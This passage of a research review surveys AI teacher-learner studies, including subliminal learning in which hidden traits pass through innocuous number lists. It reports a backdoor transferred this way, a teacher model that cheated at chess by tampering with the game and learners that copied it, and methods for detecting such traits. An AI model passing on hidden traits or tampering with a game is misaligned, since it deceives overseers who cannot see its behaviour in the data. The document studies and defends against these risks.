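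Liu and Wu also gave the teacher two false descriptions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One presented it as a leading model for which step limits hardly mattered, and the other as a tiny model that needed constant guidance. None of the 48 skills the teacher then proposed passed the practice test. Because the descriptions were extreme, this result doesn't show how much harm an ordinary misjudgement would do.

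In another test, two learners used each other's skills. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 93.3% of the time with its own skills and 83.3% with those written for Gemini-3.8-Flash. Gemini-3.8-Flash succeeded 93.3% of the time with its own skills and 90.0% with DeepSeek's. Each learner still did better with the other's skills than with none, so some of the advice was evidently useful to both.

Comparing the two teachers doesn't isolate the value of the written hypotheses, because the first teacher also had its experimental results. A model of the learner also doesn't always help. Qwen3-1.7B was too weak to benefit from either teacher. GPT-5.4-Mini and Gemini-3.8-Flash already succeeded almost 90% of the time, and the second teacher helped them at least as much as the first.

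A strong teacher may misjudge what a weak learner can follow, so it is sensible to test each note on the learner. *AgentBrew* (2026) describes notes that look plausible to the teacher but skip intermediate steps or use terms the learner doesn't understand. Its system therefore accepts a note only if the learner, with the note in its prompt, succeeds at the task it had failed.

Liu and Wu's method produces one text that suits the learner and another that suits the overseer. The learner needs only to be told to fetch all the stock levels at once. An overseer would also want the hypothesis that the learner runs out of steps, because it explains the instruction and suggests a way to check it. Such checks are worthwhile because later tests can contradict earlier ones. In a longer run, Claude Sonnet 5 found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash could restock eight items but not twelve, and mentioned the failure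 in its next skill, but a later experiment in the same run found no limit at any size tested. Liu and Wu measured how the skills affected the learner, but not whether the hypotheses helped anyone supervise the pair.

### Stepping in too soon

A good teacher also leaves the learner alone at the right times. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistants Overassist*, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2 as teachers. The learner, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, worked on 1,500 mathematics, code-debugging and brain-teaser problems. The teacher had the solution and saw the learner's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, it could wait or send a message, but it could send only one message per problem.

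On average, the teachers stepped in on 90% of the problems, after only 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B stepped in most readily, typically before seeing 100 characters. They intervened on 98% and 100%, respectively, of the problems that the learner would have solved alone. Gemini 3 Flash intervened less readily, especially in mathematics, where it stepped in 37% of the time. In debugging, telling GPT-5.2 to intervene only if truly necessary had almost no effect.

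In one brain teaser, the word BEETROOT changes letter by letter into YOURSELF, and the solver has to recognize the advice "be true to yourself" by its sound. GPT-5.2 told the learner what the first word sounds like when the learner had written only that the sequence started with "BEETRO". A human participant commented after the learner had gone through the whole sequence, and only suggested saying the phrase aloud.

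That participant was one of 50 people who taught the same learner on 30 of the brain teasers. Half of them saw the reasoning piece by piece, as the models had, and stepped in 74% of the time, on average after 74% of the reasoning. On the same teasers, the models stepped in 94% of the time, after 24% of the reasoning. The models revealed the full solution in 14.2% of their messages and nearly revealed it in another 45.1%. For people, the figures were 5.4% and 29.7%.

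The models could tell when help was unnecessary if they had enough information. When they saw the learner's complete reasoning and whether the answer was right, they stepped in on 54% of all problems and on fewer than 3% of those the learner had solved. In the first condition, nobody told them whether the answer was right, but they could have compared more of the reasoning with the solution, without penalty, before stepping in.

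People seemed to have aims besides a correct answer. Those who saw the complete reasoning still commented on 40% of the correct solutions, sometimes to praise the learner and sometimes to point out a bad step that hadn't affected the answer.

### Immediate success without learning

The models' help worked in the short term. In the piece-by-piece condition, 25.5% of interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4% did the reverse, for a net gain of about 20 points.

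To see whether the learner had gained anything lasting, Teo and colleagues gave it a new problem that required the same skill. The learner's prompt also contained the earlier problem, the teacher's message and the revised solution. Its accuracy was 2 points lower in mathematics, 4 points lower in debugging and 4 points higher in brain teasers than when it attempted the new problem from scratch. None of these differences was statistically significant.

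The researchers suspect the messages were too specific. For example, a message about what BEETROOT sounds like doesn't help the learner with the next puzzle. A message can also give away so much that the learner has little left to reason about. In debugging, the learner had a net gain of 24 points when it had to answer immediately after the message, compared with 17 when it could continue reasoning.

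However, the learner may have had little chance to learn, because it saw only one earlier problem and received no training. When the prompt contained the learner's own unaided attempt instead of the teacher's help, accuracy changed by −1, −3 and +3 points, so the help itself changed accuracy by about one point in each subject. In the experiment by Saha and colleagues, LLaMA-7B did improve on new questions, but its prompt contained up to ten explained examples.

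The transfer test also covered only the models' messages, so it doesn't show whether people's gentler hints would have taught the learner more. The results don't show how much a human pupil would have learned either, because the learner was a language model.

An overseer would have trouble finding out why these teachers stepped in so early. Their instructions allowed a yes or no and a message to the learner, but prohibited any explanation of the decision.

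### Teaching web agents on a budget

Teo and colleagues' teachers could help on every problem without penalty, but *When and What to Teach* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treated each call to the teacher as an expense. GPT-4o taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a much smaller model, to carry out tasks on simulated websites. The tasks arrived one after another, and only the learner's first attempt at each counted. After a failure, the program could ask GPT-4o to demonstrate the task and then train the learner to prefer the teacher's actions to its own.

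A call is wasted if the teacher fails as well. This happened often, since GPT-4o solved only 84 of the 125 tasks in one benchmark, MiniWoB, and 73 of the 150 in another, TimeWarp. Before each call, the program therefore looks up similar tasks on which it has already asked for help:

p = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if GPT-4o produced a usable demonstration for earlier task i and 0 if it didn't, and the weight wᵢ is larger for more similar tasks. Suppose there are three earlier tasks, with weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and GPT-4o succeeded only on the last. Then p = 0.5 / 2.0 = 0.25. This is below the threshold of 0.35 for MiniWoB, so the program doesn't call the teacher. If the program has too little experience with similar tasks, it calls the teacher even when p is below the threshold.

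The program also trains the learner on only three or four moves from the demonstration and three or four from the failed attempt. It selects the moves in the demonstration that the learner is least likely to make, and the moves in the failed attempt that the learner is most likely to repeat.

One task required an item beginning with "Gua" and ending with "uam". GPT-4o typed the first letters, picked "Guam" from the suggestions, changed it to "Guaguam" and submitted it. The program kept GPT-4o's moves for bringing up the suggestions and editing the text, but dropped the final click, which the learner could already do. It also kept the moves that had led to "Guamau" in the learner's own attempt.

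Zhang, Cao and colleagues tried this with DPO and SimPO, two methods that train a model to prefer one set of moves to another. On average, the program made 22.6% fewer calls to the teacher and used 52.1% less computation to train the learner.

| Benchmark and training method | Tasks solved, full teaching | Tasks solved, budgeted teaching | Teacher calls, full | Teacher calls, budgeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
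| MiniWoB, DPO | 37.5 of 125 | 40.5 of 125 | 87 | 65 |
| MiniWoB, SimPO | 44.5 of 125 | 40.5 of 125 | 76.5 | 63.5 |
| TimeWarp, DPO | 41 of 150 | 39 of 150 | 105 | 76.5 |
| TimeWarp, SimPO | 50 of 150 | 46 of 150 | 97.5 | 77 |

With DPO, success stayed roughly level, but with SimPO, which worked better to begin with, the savings reduced the number of solved tasks by four on each benchmark. The untaught learner solved 30 tasks on MiniWoB and 14 on TimeWarp, so most of the benefit of teaching remained.

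This system doesn't need a theory of the learner's mind, because it reads the learner's probabilities directly from the learner's network. It only has to estimate the teacher's abilities. It also doesn't give any reasons in words. An overseer could still read the selected moves as a rough list of what is difficult for the learner, but would have to work out why the suggestions menu is hard for it.

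### Teachers that already have the answer

Nobody had trained GPT-4o to give demonstrations that suited this learner. Developers often train weaker models on the reasoning of a stronger model that has learned to solve problems, but the weaker models can't always use that reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) trained a model specifically to explain. They gave it each problem with its solution, so it only had to explain how one leads to the other.

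The teacher began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. It practised on fewer than 17,000 problems in mathematics and coding. A second Qwen model of the same size played the learner during this training, and the teacher's reward depended on how that learner responded to each explanation:

reward = S − λD

S measures whether the explanation is sufficient. The learner reads the problem and the explanation, and the program records the probability that it gives to each word of the correct solution (strictly, each token, which may be only part of a word):

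S = average of log P(word) + α · lowest log P(word)

D measures how implausible the explanation is to the learner. At each word of the explanation, the program compares the teacher's prediction of the next word with the learner's. The teacher makes its prediction with the solution in its prompt. The learner has only the problem and the explanation so far. The gap between the two predictions is the KL divergence:

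d = Σ P(word | teacher) · log [P(word | teacher) / P(word | learner)]

D = average d + α · highest d

The gap is zero if the two models' predictions agree, and large if the teacher assigns a high probability to a word and the learner assigns it a very low one. Cetin and colleagues set λ to 3 and α to 0.01. The terms with α penalize a single step that is very improbable under the learner's predictions, even in a long text where that step would barely affect the average.

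With S alone, the teacher could score well by repeating the solution. A language model that has just read a solution readily predicts the same words again, so S would be high even though the learner had learned no method. D penalizes this because the learner is unlikely to predict the solution at that point.

One of their example problems asks for the range of x⁴ + 4x² + 4 when x is at least 0. The answer is every number from 4 upwards. Suppose the explanation begins with this answer. The teacher might give the word "4" a probability of 0.9, while the learner, which has read only the problem, gives it 0.01. If all the other words count as one alternative, then

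d = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.99) ≈ 3.8

A more natural opening would be to try x = 0. If the teacher gives this a probability of 0.6 and the learner gives it 0.4, d is only about 0.08. Once the explanation has shown that the expression equals 4 at x = 0 and grows from there, the learner also gives "4" a high probability, so the teacher's penalty for stating the answer is very small.

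### What the learners gained

Cetin and colleagues trained new learners on the finished explanations and tested them on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH 500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). The table gives the average of the three scores.

| What the learner trained on | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 39.2% | 53.2% |
| Edited reasoning from QwQ | not reported | 60.8% |
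| Edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 | 46.6% | 71.5% |
| The new teacher's explanations | 49.5% | 73.2% |
| Explanations from a teacher trained without D | 34.1% | not reported |

The last row confirms the danger of rewarding sufficiency alone. Without D, the teacher learned to repeat the solution, and its learner did worse than a learner with no further training. Leaving out the terms with α did less harm. The learner still scored 47.4%, but the explanations became much longer and more repetitive.

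The lead over DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is small. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, each of the new teacher's learners solved only one more than the same learner taught with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The advantage was clearer when the learners trained on only 1,000 problems, with scores of 47.4% against 42.4% for the smaller learner and 71.4% against 65.6% for the larger. Even a tie would be impressive, because DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, almost a hundred times as many as the new teacher.

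Before the reinforcement learning began, Cetin and colleagues briefly trained the small teacher on edited reasoning from the large one, DeepSeek-R1. The learner that evaluated the small teacher's explanations was also trained on this material. The method requires a known solution to every problem, so it can't produce explanations for problems that nobody has solved.

The teacher's skill at explaining carried over to a puzzle it had not been trained on, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Learners trained on the teacher's explanations did better than a model trained directly on the puzzle with reinforcement learning.

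### Whether people can use the explanations

D measures the probability that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters assigns to the steps, though Cetin and colleagues describe it as a check that the steps are interpretable. They compared some of the explanations with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning themselves, choosing cases where their own reward showed a particularly large improvement. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes referred to a calculator that it didn't have, while the new teacher included extra checks of the answer. Cetin and colleagues report no test in which other people read the explanations, learned from them or looked for errors.

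People may well find the explanations readable, because language models learn from human writing and a step that a model rates as likely will often seem natural to a person too. But the explanations were on average 39% longer than the edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and that length is a bigger problem for a busy overseer than for a learner that can train on thousands of long texts.

The explanations are also misleading about how they were written. The teacher has the solution from the start but writes as if it were still looking for one. The explanation for the range problem begins, "Okay, so I need to find the range of the function". This pretence helps the learner, which will later have to solve problems without seeing the solution. But an overseer who didn't know about it could mistake the text for a record of how the teacher found the answer.

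## Traits that pass from teacher to learner unseen

An overseer can read everything a teacher sends to a learner and still not know what the learner has learned. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case. A language model instructed to love cats wrote lists of numbers that contained nothing about cats, and a second model trained on those lists sometimes began to name the cat as its favourite animal. Milli and colleagues' jointly trained networks also used examples that people couldn't interpret, but unlike this teacher, those networks were rewarded in training for communicating.

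### The experiment

The usual procedure, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, also follow, has four steps.

1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before every conversation. It begins, "You love cats. You think about cats all the time."
2. The teacher continues thousands of short lists of random numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
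3. A program discards every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. About 10,000 replies remain.
4. The researchers fine-tune the learner on these replies, which means that they train an existing model further on new material. The learner never sees the prompt about cats. They then ask for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

A control learner gets the same training on numbers from a teacher without the cat prompt.

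Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and less consistently in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service they used, so *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the animal experiment on downloadable models. It confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and, more weakly, in Gemma 3 4B.

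The effect can be very large. When the teacher was prompted to love Donald Trump, the Qwen learner named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen learners whose teachers were prompted to love elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. A third model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect for any trait.

Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the teacher's lists from the control lists, but it did barely better than guessing, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also expected one-digit numbers to leave less room for a hidden signal than three-digit ones, but the effect was stronger with one-digit numbers.

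### Why the base model matters

For a trait to pass unseen, teacher and learner usually have to start as the same base model. Cloud and colleagues could not pass a liking for owls from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a skill. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, then had it answer questions unrelated to spelling. In the best setup, training on those answers raised the letter-counting score of a learner with the same base model from 27.3% to 59.8%. A learner based on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although it reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

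Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains this. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that a single, sufficiently small training step on any teacher output, whatever its subject, moves the learner's weights towards the teacher's.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose that a model's output is one number and that both models start from the same weights. The teacher's weights then change by a small amount δ, which gives it the trait. For any input, the two outputs now differ by about g · δ, where g measures how strongly the output responds to each weight. To reduce the difference, training moves the learner's weights by η(g · δ)g, where η is the step size. To see whether this step points towards the teacher, multiply it by δ:

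η(g · δ)g · δ = η(g · δ)² ≥ 0

A square is never negative, so the step can't move the learner away from the teacher, whether the input is about cats or numbers. If the learner starts from different weights, the difference between the outputs doesn't equal g · δ, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem is not a full explanation, because getting slightly closer to the teacher's weights doesn't ensure that the learner acquires a particular trait. The most common version of the experiment also uses a system prompt, which changes no weights, so it needs another explanation.

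The rule about base models has exceptions. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) note in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that traits can pass between different models when the teacher's material covers a wide range of topics. They also used a variant in which a model prompted to have a trait only selects from existing training examples, and the trait reached learners with other base models.

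### A direction in the activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to shift the model's behaviour, for example towards talking about cats. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the cat prompt acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the learner acquires a similar vector during training. They calculated both:

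v(teacher) = average of (activations with the cat prompt − activations with a neutral prompt)

v(learner) = average of (learner's activations − original model's activations)

The two vectors pointed in similar directions. To test whether they caused the effect, the researchers removed the first vector from a teacher while it wrote its numbers under the cat prompt. Its learner acquired almost no liking for cats. A teacher with the vector but no cat prompt did pass on the trait. Undoing the change along the second vector in a trained learner removed more than half of the effect, but not all of it.

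They propose that numbers can carry a liking for cats because the vector that makes the model talk about cats also slightly shifts which numbers it picks, in a way specific to that model. The filter removes the talk about cats but leaves the shifted numbers. The learner can reproduce those numbers by acquiring the vector, which also gives it the liking for cats. In a different model, a cat vector would shift the numbers differently, so the same lists wouldn't favour learning that vector.

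This account predicts that a trait passes to the learner only if a steering vector can produce it. Blank and colleagues tested this prediction on 16 animals. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect on Qwen's stated preferences, and the learners didn't acquire a preference for the animal. The peacock vector worked well, but the learner needed ten passes through the data, instead of two, to acquire the preference.

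Earlier studies looked for an explanation in the numbers themselves. One proposed that the model internally links particular numbers to particular animals, such as "087" to "owl". Another found that the signal is at the few positions where teachers with different traits would pick different numbers. Blank and colleagues accept that such studies can locate the signal but point out that they don't explain how it changes the learner.

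### A side effect of low-cost training

Nief and colleagues put the emphasis on the training method. Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every weight in a model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is one of the model's original tables of weights, B and A are two narrow tables whose width r is called the rank, and α sets the size of the correction. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers. LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts only 2 × 8 × 4,000 = 64,000.

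If the effect is a by-product of this restriction, it should depend on the rank and vanish under full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues found that it does both. With a teacher that preferred wolves, the learner named wolves in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with about 9% for the original model. They suspect that a learner with the right amount of freedom matches the teacher's numbers by taking on its preference instead of just learning which numbers are common.

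The effect also depended on the prompt. The rank-32 learner had trained with Qwen's default system prompt. Without that prompt, it named wolves in only 13% of answers. For cats and eagles, switching the LoRA correction on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect. An overseer who tested such a learner under a different prompt could easily miss its hidden trait.

### Whether both accounts can be true

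The two accounts are largely compatible, because one describes what the learner acquires and the other describes the training that lets the learner acquire it. Blank and colleagues also found no effect under full fine-tuning in three models, and suggest that the learner then acquires the vector too weakly for anyone to notice. Nief and colleagues found that, at ranks below 64, a single direction in the LoRA correction carries most of the effect. The dependence on the prompt also fits both accounts if the learner applies its vector mainly after a familiar prompt.

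Strict versions of the claim, in which LoRA is necessary, are harder to defend. Hu and colleagues produced the effect without LoRA in two Llama models that had barely shown it before, by training only the table that turns each piece of text into numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned two learners on a cat-loving teacher's numbers, then used the learners to interpret requests for an image generator. For the request "My favorite animal", the generator drew cats 21 percentage points more often than with the original model. This result covers only one request and two learners, but it is difficult to reconcile with the claim that LoRA is necessary.

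A single steering vector isn't always enough either. The best one Dubiński and colleagues found for letter counting reached 48.8% accuracy, while the learner reached 59.8%. When the right count was between 11 and 15, higher than any in the teacher's training, the vector produced no correct answers and the learner got 11.1% right. They added the vector at only one layer and one position in the text, so a less restricted vector might have done better.

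Nobody outside OpenAI knows how its service fine-tuned models, so the strong results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 can't decide between the accounts.

### A related trait instead of the same one

The learner may also acquire something other than the teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one teacher's output changed the probability of 30 possible answers, such as 30 colours:

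gain = average of log [P(answer after training) / P(answer before training)]

In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more in the learner than the teacher's own, and in 508 of those, a trait from the same group did, such as a colour of similar hue. A teacher that loved emerald could increase the learner's preference for "green" more than for "emerald". The teacher's own trait still gained the most in about 25% of cases, far more than the 3% expected by chance, so the transfer is specific but imprecise.

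When the teacher loved vermilion, all four shades of red that Zhao and Zhong tracked became more likely in the learner by about the same amount at first. By the end, "red" was about 54,000 times as likely as in a control learner (a natural-log gain of 10.89), but "vermilion" was only 1.2 times as likely (a gain of 0.16).

A learner can even fail to pick up the teacher's attitude. Amjith and colleagues trained learners on numbers from teachers that hated cats. These learners named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as the learners of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). The attitude did make a difference for the colour crimson, which learners named as their favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it. So an overseer who knew the teacher's exact prompt could still predict the wrong trait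 in the learner.

### How far the risk extends

Besides a harmless liking for cats, Dubiński and colleagues transferred a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour only when a trigger appears. Their teachers answered in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. The learners, trained on number lists, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with male names. In another test, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Its learners tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

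In both tests, the learner trained on the visible numbers and on the teacher's probabilities for other likely choices at each position, which someone reading the lists would not see. The backdoor also passed through the visible numbers alone, but less reliably, and only with 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000. The learner's rate of French answers peaked at 17% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

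Reading the exchange is therefore not always enough to know what a learner learned. But the experiments don't show that every teacher passes on hidden traits. The researchers gave their teachers the traits deliberately, some models barely respond, and a different base model usually prevents the transfer. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and leave open how much this matters in commercial training. Still, the main condition, a shared base model, is fairly common. For example, Cetin and colleagues' teacher of written explanations and its smaller learner both began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This doesn't show that anything unwanted passed between them, but reading the explanations couldn't rule it out.

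### Searching for a text that describes the trait

The simple classifier failed to find the signal, but the model that wrote the numbers can help to recover it. If a prompt about cats produced the lists, that prompt should also predict them better than any other. Hu and colleagues therefore look for the prompt s with the lowest loss:

loss(s) = average of −log P(numbers | s)

Across four animals, the loss averaged 0.523 with an empty prompt and 0.410 with the true prompt. Nobody can try every possible text, so SALVE starts with a "soft prompt", a set of adjustable numbers that takes the place of words. SALVE tunes the soft prompt to predict the lists, then prompts the model to put it into words. SALVE builds the text sentence by sentence and keeps the versions with the lowest loss.

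The resulting prompts had an average loss of 0.437, and 18 of 20 named the right animal. With LARGO, the earlier method on which SALVE builds, 17 of 20 did. Seven other prompt-search methods never produced a prompt that named the animal, and several returned gibberish.

SALVE also recovered the animal from lists that had hardly changed the learner. An overseer can therefore use it to find problems in training data in advance, but it doesn't show what a particular learner picked up. The recovered text may also include invented details. In a test with data that encouraged flattery, one recovered prompt contained a promise to give only compliments, followed by the phrase "very judgmental about carbs".

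### Reading the trait from the learner's weights

Amjith and colleagues examine the learner itself and don't need the training data. Their "weight lens" subtracts the original weights from the learner's and checks which word the changes favour:

score(w) = Σ ‖τᵀΔW‖²

Here τ is the direction that stands for word w in the original model's activations, and ΔW is the change in one table of weights. The score is high if the changes push strongly along that direction. Among 12,688 English words, the teacher's trait ranked first for 24 of 30 learners and in the top ten for all 30. For the other six, the lens ranked a closely related word first, "kitten" for the five cat learners and "turquoise" for one teal learner. The lens also did better than questioning the learners. Among 30 possible answers, it ranked the trait first for 25 learners, while ranking by changes in the probabilities of the learners'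 answers did so for at most 17.

The basic version fails if the teacher hated the trait. For 19 such learners, the trait never reached the top ten, and the leading words included "coward" and "stressful". A modified version that scored phrases such as "hate owl" ranked the right phrase first for 11 of the 19, but it chose from a list of only 90 phrases about animals or colours, which an overseer who didn't know what to look for wouldn't have.

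Egan and colleagues designed STIFLE for a trait that nobody has guessed. One teacher produces material for several unrelated tasks, and the researchers train a separate learner on each. They assume that the trait changes every learner's weights in much the same way, while useful skills vary from task to task. STIFLE therefore favours directions in which the change has a high average and a low variance across learners.

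Suppose three learners change by 1.05, 1.05 and 0.90 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 10 and 6 along a skill's. The skill has the larger average change, 6 against 1. But dividing each average by the variance of the changes gives 200 for the trait and about 0.56 for the skill, so the trait stands out.

In tests with animal preferences, STIFLE found a direction whose removal suppressed the preference without harming task performance. A large change along the same direction made the learner mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, which gives an overseer a readable clue. However, STIFLE always returns a direction, even when there is no trait, so a person has to judge what it means. Egan and colleagues tested it on one small model with LoRA, and only on traits that the teacher had in every task. They haven't tried it on a backdoor like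 the rule about French, which might leave a less consistent mark.

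## Teaching people what an agent has learned

When STIFLE finds a direction in a learner's weights, a person still has to work out what it means. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025, first posted in 2023) took directions from inside the chess program AlphaZero and tried to teach four of the world's best players what those directions stood for. Here the learner is a person, and the teacher, AlphaZero, may have learned things about chess that no person knows.

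AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and plays better than any person. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already found many human chess concepts in the network. Schut and colleagues looked in two of the network's late layers for concepts that people lack.

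Later work on a different chess network suggests that this was a sensible place to look. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could read human concepts such as control of the centre from the network's early layers with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength.

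### Finding a concept in the network

Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of numbers, v, with one number for each activation in a layer. To measure how strongly a position shows the concept, they multiply each activation by its number in v and add up the results. This total is v · z, where z is the list of activations.

To find v, the program compares the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers with a weaker line that the search rejected. It then looks for the simplest v that scores the preferred line at least as high at every move:

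minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of the weaker one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the numbers in v, ignoring minus signs. Keeping it small leaves most of the numbers at zero, so that the concept involves few activations. (A list of zeros would also satisfy the formula as printed, so the program presumably requires some minimum difference as well.)

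Suppose a layer had only three activations, with the values (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 1, 3) in the weaker one. The list (0, 1, 0) gives the preferred line a score of 5 and the weaker line 1, so it separates them with a single activation. Because one comparison could succeed by accident, the program uses several weaker lines, which branch off from the preferred one at different moves. It also runs the comparison in reverse, because a good plan may work by avoiding something.

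The researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on the Elo scale, the usual rating of chess strength, so it should score about 61% against the weaker one. AlphaZero must have learned the difference between them late in training, so it was less likely to be a beginner's idea.

### Two filters

Most directions found this way are useless or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI agent, which they tested in four steps.

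1. Collect positions that show the concept clearly, called prototypes.
2. Choose a learner that doesn't know the concept. This is an earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
3. Train the learner to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
4. Check how often the two agree on prototypes that the learner hasn't seen.

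For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the learner on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This copy improved much less, so the gain came from the prototypes and not just from imitating a stronger player. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, learners did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. The search for a suitable learner alone eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

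The second filter is for novelty. The researchers fed grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main patterns in the activations from each set. They kept a concept if they could rebuild v more accurately from AlphaZero's patterns than from the human ones, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 would pass both.

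Passing the novelty filter doesn't prove that a concept is new to people. A plan that grandmasters know but rarely get to play could also pass, because the comparison covers only games, not what players know. Schut and colleagues accept that their concepts may closely resemble familiar ones, such as giving up a piece for a lasting advantage.

The teachability test also favours concepts that suit a particular kind of learner. The learner was an earlier version of AlphaZero that shared much of the final version's internal workings, and the experiments on hidden traits show how much a common origin can help a learner. It also received the teacher's probabilities for every possible move, whereas people would see only lines of play. Nobody tried to teach people the rejected concepts, so it is unknown whether the test identifies what people can learn.

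### Four grandmasters

All four players were current or former world champions. They solved puzzles in which the right answer was AlphaZero's move. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each, but nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were.

In the first phase, the players solved puzzles without help. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or third phase.

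| Player | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. Each player studied different concepts, 13 in all. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues call this statistically significant and report a standard error (the likely size of the chance variation in an average) of 0.12, which looks too small. If eight scores rise, three stay level and two fall, and the total gain is 11 puzzles, the standard error across 13 concepts can't be much below 0.3. The improvement may still be more than luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure implies. Schut and colleagues describe the study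 as a proof of concept.

The larger problem is that Schut and colleagues report no control group. No players solved both sets of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's answers in between, or after studying answers unrelated to the concepts. The players might therefore have improved because the later puzzles were easier, or because they had realised that the obvious move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility and reply that players at this level always look for hidden ideas. That is a fair point, but a world champion who solves none of the first 12 puzzles has good reason to look for a different sort of answer in the later ones.

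Unfortunately, the test on people lacked the comparison used for the AI learner, which was with random positions from AlphaZero's games. Milli and colleagues made a similar comparison when they tested a neural teacher's examples on people. The comparison matters because people can learn from watching superhuman play even when the examples aren't specially selected. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research showing that human Go players improved after AlphaGo introduced them to unconventional moves. Grandmasters might also have improved by simply studying some of AlphaZero's surprising moves.

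### Whether they understood the concept

Even with a control group, a higher score wouldn't prove that the players had grasped a concept. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further up the board, which provokes Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakens the defence of Black's king, so AlphaZero can then give up its queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a bishop and a knight worth 6 together. White is better after this sacrifice if Black's pawn has moved, but lost if it hasn't.

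In another puzzle for the same concept, White starts with a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king, which most players would consider reckless. Schut and colleagues admit that the connection between the two puzzles isn't obvious. Their best description, which would also fit a lot of good chess, is that the plan uses tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term aims.

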